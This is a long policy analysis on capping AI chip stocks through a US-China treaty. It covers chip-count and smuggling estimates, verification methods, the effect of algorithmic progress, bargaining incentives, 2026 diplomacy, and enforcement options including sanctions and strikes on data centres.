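A cap would take effect in a market where demand for chips already exceeds supply. CNAS (2026) found that AI companies had consistently wanted to expand their computing capacity faster than suppliers could manage, and that chip manufacturing was becoming the tightest constraint. Five American companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. A cap near current stocks would therefore prevent a lot of planned investment and the services companies hoped to sell with it.

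Those services could suffer even if a country gave up developing new models. In the invented example, the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents. If it uses half of them to serve customers, a ceiling of 4 million would force it to cut those services by at least a fifth, even if it used no chips for research. More efficient software could make up some of the loss. But scientists, hospitals and small businesses would compete for a fixed amount of computing capacity, and many new uses would never get started.

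Astral Codex Ten's author fears an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, but he also thinks that holding back technology has usually caused avoidable poverty and death. Plan A appeals to him because it would keep expanding the use of AI under supervision. A permanent stock cap would give up much of that benefit.

A treaty could let companies go on serving customers by setting a low ceiling for chips with fast connections to one another and a much higher one for chips with slow connections. Scher and colleagues note that with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody upgraded the cables. A more basic difficulty is that an intelligence recursion would need many finished models doing research, and the chips with slow connections could run those too.

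Cap-and-trade is another way to reduce the cost, because permits would go to whoever could make the most money from them. But a company racing to superintelligence might outbid a hospital while the country stayed within its cap. Protecting civilian uses would take separate rules about who gets the chips and what they may do with them.

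## How accurately could chips be counted, and how long would a cap hold?

A cap would be worth those drawbacks only if inspectors could count chips well enough to enforce it. No country has opened its whole stock to inspectors, so the available figures are estimates by outside researchers using company accounts, trade records and press reports. These estimates show roughly how much the United States and China could know about each other's chips before a treaty. Inspectors with access to factories and data centres should be able to count much more accurately.

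### How many chips there are

The fullest public count is Epoch AI's, which starts from chip companies' revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides each quarter's AI hardware revenue among its chip models, then uses reported prices to estimate how many of each Nvidia shipped. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then, assuming chips take three months to go into service.

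Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. If the world total were that uncertain, the true figure could be from about 14 million to 28 million, though errors for different chips probably cancel out to some extent. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its sales, and least confident about Amazon's own chips. Its estimates cover only the largest chip designers and don't subtract retired chips.

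Any count also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, it would rise by about 35% during the 120 days Scher and colleagues would give states to make their opening declarations.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 14 million and China about 2 million. That is an American lead of about seven to one, smaller than the ten to one that AI Frontiers gives.

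Estimates of China's share of AI compute depend a good deal on what researchers count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but it counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15% of the computing performance in its dataset of large systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures it takes from Epoch AI as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

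ChinaTalk estimated China's total in two ways to check it. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and the computing that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much computing China's AI companies need for their work and got about 2.8 million. They didn't compare results until both had finished, but ChinaTalk admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

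### Smuggled chips

The largest uncertainty about China's stock is how many chips smugglers have brought in. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that the year's total would be in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands. It gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Two years later, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by the same researchers (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, more than ten times that figure, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

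Grunewald and Fist drew on reports by six news outlets, including one about a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

As part of their method, they multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adopts their ranges for 2024, roughly 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show why the estimate is so uncertain.

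Epoch AI combined this method with a second one that starts from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Treaty inspectors would do the same subtraction with a ledger, and it wouldn't show them where the missing chips went either.

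The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of 25%, partly from evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

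Epoch AI's combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is 1.3 million wide, while China's total stock may be only about 2 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 falls within the interval, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates build on Grunewald and Fist's work.

These figures come from a time of weak enforcement, so they don't show how much smuggling a treaty would miss. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. But smuggled chips would complicate the opening declaration, because China would have to declare them and American investigators could use the serial numbers to identify suppliers who had broken the law. Negotiators might have to promise not to prosecute those suppliers.

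### What China makes itself

The maximum that China could produce itself is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. The main constraint now is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI, like the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Huawei's 2026 output at no more than about 4% of Nvidia's, even if Huawei uses stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

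In a piece for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026. IFP puts American production at 6.89 million. Even the high estimate for Huawei is only 2.3% of the American figure, so the uncertainty hardly affects the balance between the two countries. But the high and low estimates differ by 98,000 chips, and a secret project could do a lot with that many.

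The memory shortage also helps inspectors for now, because a plant with plenty of processors still can't finish AI chips without memory, and foreign suppliers keep records of what they sell. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese memory production grows towards 2030. Outsiders would then have fewer foreign records to check.

### Finding hidden chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how states could check for hidden chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing follows the rules and that no undeclared computing is taking place, in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews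 with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and public information would supplement these.

Someone has to find a chip before attaching a monitoring device to it, so the search for hidden chips relies more on records, physical signs and people.

Factory records cover chips before anyone can hide them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* already estimates how much each major designer uses of three scarce inputs: advanced silicon wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. A hidden batch of chips would need all three. But some chips fail during manufacture. If plants made 10 million chips a year and inspectors knew the failure rate only to within one percentage point, about 100,000 working chips could be passed off as failures.

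Large sites are much easier to detect from their power use and heat than small ones. At the power per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for Omaha and Horinger, 15,000 H100-equivalents would need about 18 to 32 megawatts for their computing hardware. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's satellite database misses many sites below 100 megawatts. A thousand hidden chips would need only one or two megawatts, which a large factory could easily hide.

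Customs data can reveal smuggling when two countries' records disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It thinks this almost certainly understates the problem. The traced shipments are worth well under 1% of the smuggling that the Malaysian mismatch suggests.

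Such mismatches can also occur without cheating. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, found that domestic production and recorded imports account for only half of the chips of all kinds that the United States uses. A chip that arrives inside a phone or server normally counts as part of that product.

Physical inspections need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin them at once. They advised governments to focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centres, which might be hard to find and could work together over long distances. They also warned that a state breaking a treaty would probably split its training across small sites, so inspectors might need to watch places with only a few thousand chips.

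Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about, so they also need insiders to report hidden ones. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, there is a 63% chance that at least one will report it that year. If the state picks more loyal staff, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting it, that falls to about 10%.

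Grunewald and Fist propose paying informants, as the American financial regulator does. The regulator's programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Money may be less persuasive to someone in a secret Chinese or American government project, who could go to prison for talking.

Several imperfect layers together can be much stronger than any one of them. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a site and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But a government hiding a project would try to defeat all of them at once, so the real figure would be higher. Baker and colleagues say that the checks using chips and attached devices could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and some forbidden projects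 could be smaller.

### What a small error allows

The harm from a miscount depends on how much training the missing chips could do. In general,

training compute = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves. Take an H100's 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is more cautious than the 10^15 that Scher and colleagues' assumptions imply. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 15,000 missing chips could do

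15,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. A thousand chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The table shows what different counting errors would mean for a country with 14 million H100-equivalents, roughly the American total.

| Missing H100-equivalents | Share of the stock | Training compute in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
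|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| 15,000 | 0.1% | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 days |
| 140,000 | 1% | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 hours |
| 660,000 | 4.7% | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1 hour |

Even a 1% error would leave enough chips for a training run nearly as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last row is Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China. Those chips belong to many owners, and a government would have to gather them or connect them over long distances before it could use them for such a run.

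How much such errors matter depends on the cap's purpose. An error of 1% hardly matters if the cap is meant to stop one country from having far more computing power than another, but an error of 0.01% could defeat a cap meant to enforce a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

For the largest projects, declared chips are a greater danger than hidden ones. Suppose a dangerous system needed 10^28 FLOP, 20 times as much as Grok 4. With 15,000 hidden chips, a state would need about 53 years to train it. With a million declared chips, it would need about 289 days after expelling the inspectors, and adding the hidden chips would save only four days. The breakout time therefore depends almost entirely on how high the cap is, though the state could start using hidden chips without alarming anyone.

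### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

The calculations above assume that a given system always takes the same amount of computing to train, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Scher and Thiergart list this progress in algorithms among the core difficulties for any agreement on AI.

If efficiency triples every year, the same chips can do 27 times as much useful training after three years. If it rises sixfold each year, they can do 216 times as much. Even with threefold gains, 15,000 hidden chips would be as useful after three years as 405,000 are now, so inspectors would have to count more and more precisely to keep the risk from them the same.

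Suppose a forbidden project would need five years with a million chips at today's efficiency. If the state running it could adopt each improvement as it came, threefold yearly gains in efficiency would cut the time to about 20 months, and sixfold gains to about 15. If the state waited three years before breaking the treaty, the project would take little more than two months after threefold yearly gains, or about eight days after sixfold gains.

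The true rate of algorithmic progress is hard to establish. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. That range is a poor guide to training, because it concerns finished models and because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. But it shows how much an estimate can depend on what is measured. Negotiators who wanted to adjust a cap for better algorithms would have to agree on a measure, and a country whose companies had made a breakthrough would have a reason not to disclose it.

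Hardware can also improve in ways that the counting unit misses. An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Agent capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about three-quarters. Under a fixed cap, a country that replaced old chips with new ones could run many more AI researchers without changing its official total. Negotiators could revise the unit, but they would have to recalculate each country's stock.

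States could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but they would have to destroy working chips that their companies had paid for. A cap of 10 million H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 370,000 in three years to offset threefold yearly gains, or to about 46,000 to offset sixfold gains. Chips wouldn't wear out fast enough to meet either limit. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, so even if factories stopped making chips, an evenly aged stock would shrink by only a sixth to a third of its original size each year. Offsetting threefold gains would require a cut of two-thirds in the first year alone.

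A cap might also slow progress in algorithms. With fewer chips for experiments, researchers could test fewer ideas, although they would have more reason to look for algorithms that need less computation. It is hard to know which effect would be larger, especially if AI systems do more of the research.

States could also limit the research itself. *The Closing Window* outlines a regime that already limits research into distributed training, and a treaty could extend those limits to methods that make training more efficient. This would address the cause of the problem, but algorithms can't be tracked by serial number as chips can, and a few people can work on them with modest equipment. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to judge what researchers were working on, the kind of judgement a stock cap was meant to avoid.

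### Counting chips or watching projects

Inspectors can use a chip count mainly to establish what a country cannot do. At 40% utilisation, a site with 100,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the treaty banned only runs above 10^27 FLOP, inspectors who knew the number of chips could rule out a violation at that site over those 90 days without checking what the chips were used for.

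A lower limit is much harder to verify. Over the same 90 days, the site has 216 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) available, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 700,000. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the site's time. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator would keep a register of everything the chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a violation. They expect this to be difficult, partly because rival states would have to build computers that both could trust.

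Watching AI projects, as MAIM requires, addresses the danger more directly than counting chips, because a chip count is only a rough guide to what a rival's AI might do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Even a perfect count of the world's chips would not have shown which ones were being used for the most advanced research.

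But the evidence about projects is much less reliable. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have less access and more reason to suspect deception.

Even when counting chips, inspectors can measure their error only for the chips they can reach. They can check their accuracy at declared sites by counting twice, but they have to guess what share of chips is hidden, as Epoch AI did for smuggling. Baker and colleagues also point out that confirming a state has obeyed a technical rule doesn't show that the rule prevents the harm it was written for. If a million chips are enough to build a dangerous system, a cap of a million would not stop a state from building one, however accurate the count.

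## Would the United States and China accept a cap, and what would enforce it?

Inspectors can only count chips that governments let them see, so a cap would first need American and Chinese consent. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, and any cap would either reduce that lead or preserve it. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, doubts that either country would accept inferiority. He thinks that China intends to use science and technology to match or overtake the United States, and that the United States has reason to press ahead to defend Western values with AI.

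### The price of a deal

A simple example shows when both countries could still gain from a cap. Suppose a race would produce benefits worth 100 without a disaster, and the United States expects to get 70 and China 30. Both see a 20% chance of a disaster that would leave them with nothing, so racing is worth 56 to the United States and 24 to China. If a cap would reduce the benefits to 90 and the chance of disaster to 2%, the expected benefits would be about 88. Both countries would do better than by racing if the United States got between 64% and 72% of that.

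The deal fails if both countries are optimistic about winning. Suppose the United States expects 80 from the race and China, confident of catching up, expects 40. They can't both be right, but the United States wants at least 73% of what the cap leaves and China wants at least 36%, which together exceed 100%. A deal would become possible again if they feared disaster more. If both thought a race had a 40% chance of ending in disaster, they would settle for about 54% and 27%, even while overconfident about winning.

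There are signs that both countries are optimistic about the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, says China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

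The United States can also restrict China's chips without restricting its own. IFP forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing capacity from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If American enforcement closed both routes and China couldn't replace the lost capacity, China would have about 60% of the forecast total. An American official could therefore reasonably question how much a treaty would add.

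This advantage may not last. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) think further American restrictions will push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If they are right, the United States would get its best terms by negotiating while China still needs foreign chips, but China would do better to wait. The United States could make waiting less attractive by offering to sell China chips. Trump has said that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer models have overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Negotiators could make such sales depend on inspections, though American critics of China would object to both the sales and the inspections.

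Military uses make the bargain harder. Neither government is likely to welcome foreign inspectors in a military data centre, but exempting those sites would create a large loophole. If the United States could exempt 5% of a stock of 14 million H100-equivalents, it would have 700,000 exempt, nearly as many as the world's largest site had in May 2026. Running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, these could perform about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times the training compute of Grok 4.

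China would also have to consider whether an American promise would last. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president could make an executive agreement instead, but the next president could abandon it, and Trump has about two years left in office. A country that had scrapped chips to comply would take a long time to replace them.

### What inspections would give away

Arms control is rare, even though countries could save a lot of money by arming less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame the monitoring it requires. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rival attack it. If the rival needs more access than the state can safely allow, there is no deal, even if both would prefer to have fewer weapons.

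One example is Iraq, which had some reason to fear United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services.

This problem is especially bad for AI models. An inspector who examined a company's models and code closely enough to detect an intelligence recursion might learn how to run one. A trained model is also a file that a thief can copy. Chips are easier to inspect without exposing secrets, because an inspector can read a serial number without seeing what the chip is computing, and knowing that a building holds 100,000 H100s doesn't help anyone build a better algorithm.

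But a ledger of chips would help an attacker choose targets. Suppose a country keeps 60% of its chips in 20 huge sites that satellites can see and 40% in 400 smaller ones that its rival can't find. If the rival destroyed every site it knew about, 40% of the chips would survive. With a complete ledger, it would know about all 420 sites. Hitting 400 small targets would be difficult, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have states move small groups of chips into larger facilities, leaving fewer targets to hit.

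An accurate count could also reveal weakness. A country that had exaggerated its stock of chips to discourage an attack, or to seem closer to winning, could no longer bluff. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore still applies to chips, though less strongly than to models.

To limit the exposure, each state could hand over an encrypted ledger that nobody could alter later. Inspectors would open a few entries at a time and visit those sites. If 5% of the entries were false, inspectors who checked 50 at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. The rival would learn the locations of only those 50 sites. This method wouldn't find sites missing from the ledger, so intelligence agencies would still have to search for those.

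Under a low cap, inspectors can rule out a very large training run by counting chips alone, whereas a high cap requires them to examine what the chips are computing. A government could therefore protect its secrets by accepting a lower cap, but its companies would lose computing capacity they wanted to use.

### Diplomacy in 2026

American officials now say "super intelligence" when they mean AI in general, because Trump dislikes the usual name. They don't necessarily mean systems vastly better than humans.

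In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments should hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. They established the dialogue in September, when Xi visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both governments' announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In almost identical passages on AI, the governments promise discussion of risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither passage mentions limiting chips.

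In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By the start of December, neither government seemed to have published an account of the promised November exchange, and it is unclear whether it took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't start major military operations by itself. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.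 A chip cap would need much more, including a numerical limit, a definition of what it covers, and inspectors.

In China's account of the meeting, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Head Topics reports that the account didn't mention AI chips. The two countries were still in dispute over chips, because three days earlier the United States had announced its rule on renting them abroad, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

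So far the two countries have mostly treated AI safety and chip exports as separate subjects. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested before the dialogue began that keeping them separate might improve the talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This probably makes it easier to agree on an incident channel. But negotiators can't discuss a cap on chips without discussing who may buy them, so a cap would bring chip exports, the most contentious subject, into the safety talks.

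China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. That could give other countries a voice, but it wouldn't settle how many chips China or the United States should have.

Trump's public position is hostile to a cap. Around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He doesn't reject arms control in general, and he advocated negotiations with China and Russia, according to the White House's summary of the September visit, much of which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

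Some AI companies have asked for a slower pace. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI. These companies might find a shared slowdown easier to accept than a cap on chips, because a slowdown would let them keep buying chips to serve customers.

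The incident channel is a small test of whether the two governments can cooperate on anything harder. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's report on the channel, thinks each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably assign technical staff to share them. A chip treaty would also need domestic reporting, shared definitions and trusted staff. McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

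### What would follow a breach

If the two countries agreed on a cap, the treaty would have to say who decides whether one of them has broken it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either country could block a decision of the Executive Council. If the same rule applied to findings of a breach, a country accused of one could veto the finding.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no single power could block the return of United Nations sanctions. If a participant's complaint went unresolved, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A chip treaty could copy this by letting factories ship new chips only while both governments kept renewing their approval. Either government could then stop the other's stock of chips from growing, but this would not affect the chips a violator already had.

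The draft treaty also lets a member state take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the treaty is trying to build superintelligence. These actions are a last resort after steps such as sanctions, and the other members agree not to retaliate.

The idea is older than MAIM. In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium. Abecassis points out that this assumes states can spot dangerous progress in time and that destroying the data centre would stop it. MAIM makes the same two assumptions.

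A negotiated cap may therefore also rest on a threat of force, but it can make clearer when force would be used. Under MAIM, a state has to judge what its rival's researchers are doing and where their work will lead, whereas inspectors enforcing a cap might find 50,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse, photograph them and show other governments the serial numbers. Because the violator would have accepted the rule in advance, it would also find it harder to call the response aggression.

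This advantage depends on how the treaty defines a breach. The draft allows protective actions when someone is trying to build superintelligence, and evidence of such an attempt could be as uncertain as evidence of a recursion. Yudkowsky's airstrike would hit a country that had never agreed to the rule. A stock cap could use simpler triggers, such as an undeclared site or the expulsion of inspectors, with milder penalties when chips are missing, since that might be a clerical error.

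Using force against a nuclear power is dangerous even when the trigger is clear. If China expelled the inspectors, an American strike on Chinese data centres would carry much the same danger of war as a maiming attack. Past treaties between nuclear powers have rarely relied on such strikes. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. A response that slow could come too late under a chip cap, because a state with a million chips might finish a forbidden project in less than a year.

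Withdrawal could work faster under a chip cap, because both sides would still have their chips. Suppose each has a million H100-equivalents and a forbidden project takes 289 days. If China expelled the inspectors and the United States began its own project a week later, China would finish only a week ahead, compared with six months if it had hidden the breach for that long. With roughly equal stocks and quick detection, neither side would gain much by cheating, even if neither threatened an attack.

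Matching a violation in this way protects a country only against domination by its rival. If the main danger is that a developer will lose control of a superintelligence, a second forbidden project adds to the risk. A government worried mostly about its rival could enforce a cap by being ready to resume the race, but if it worried mostly about the technology, it would still need a way to stop the rival's project.

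If a smaller country broke the cap, the United States and China could work with the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines to cut off its supply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but it could make its own plutonium, whereas a country in its position couldn't make its own advanced chips. Force would rarely be necessary unless the violator already had enough chips.

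### Threats first, inspections later

Several proposals would combine threats with limits on chips. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with threats, writing that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification". Any state with good spies and hackers could begin without a treaty, hoping that fear of sabotage would lead its rival to accept inspections.

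If the rival refused to talk and fortified its data centres despite limited attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as proof of hostile intentions, and other states could consider "sober next steps". They don't say what those steps would be. A state might also fortify its data centres because someone kept attacking them, so this would be weaker evidence of hostility than they suggest.

This sequence also needs a believable promise. A government gains nothing by opening its sites unless it expects fewer attacks as a result, and the inspections may improve its rival's list of targets. The state making the threat could promise in writing not to attack any declared site while inspectors had access to it. Because that state could still attack, the other side would have to trust the promise at first, but each year without an attack would make it more credible.

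Abecassis prefers that states tie their threats to chip plants and large data centres. Whichever state announced that red line would then be the first to act. He asks why states haven't already made such threats to stop AI progress, apart from export controls, and suggests studying what would lead the United States or China to start. One likely reason is that neither country wants to halt its own projects, and a state that crosses a red line can't easily persuade others to respect it.

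If talks failed, the state that had drawn the line would have to attack factories and data centres that everyone could see, or admit that it had been bluffing. It could reduce this danger by setting the line above present stocks, though the threat would then restrain nobody for a while. Abecassis also suggests offering rivals a share of AI's benefits along with the threats. Both widen the range of acceptable splits in the example at the start of this section, because a threat makes racing look worse and an offer makes the deal look better, but an offer doesn't give the rival a reason to hide its chips.

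A more ambitious combination would put most advanced chips in a few monitored sites under an international organisation. Members could shut down a dangerous project with a minority vote, perhaps 30%, so its supporters couldn't block them. States capable of striking a site could still do so if the organisation failed or fell under one country's control.

The minority vote can make a shutdown likely in a real emergency without making one likely in a false alarm. Suppose there are 20 members who decide independently, and six votes are enough for a shutdown. If each member has a 10% chance of voting for one in a false alarm, the chance of reaching six votes is about 1%. If each has a 40% chance of voting for one in a real emergency, the chance of reaching six is about 87%, compared with 13% for a majority of eleven. But if any one member could act alone, a false alarm would have an 88% chance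 of leading to a shutdown. Keeping the option of unilateral strikes brings back some of that danger, although a state would presumably be slower to launch missiles than to cast a vote.

European countries could start by forming a smaller organisation and inviting others to join. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and could warn in advance that they would respond to an uncontrolled race. But most of the chips are in the United States, and it is hard to see why an American government that rejects "globalist regulation" would let six other countries turn them off. If it refused, the Europeans would have to either drop the warning or threaten a much stronger ally.
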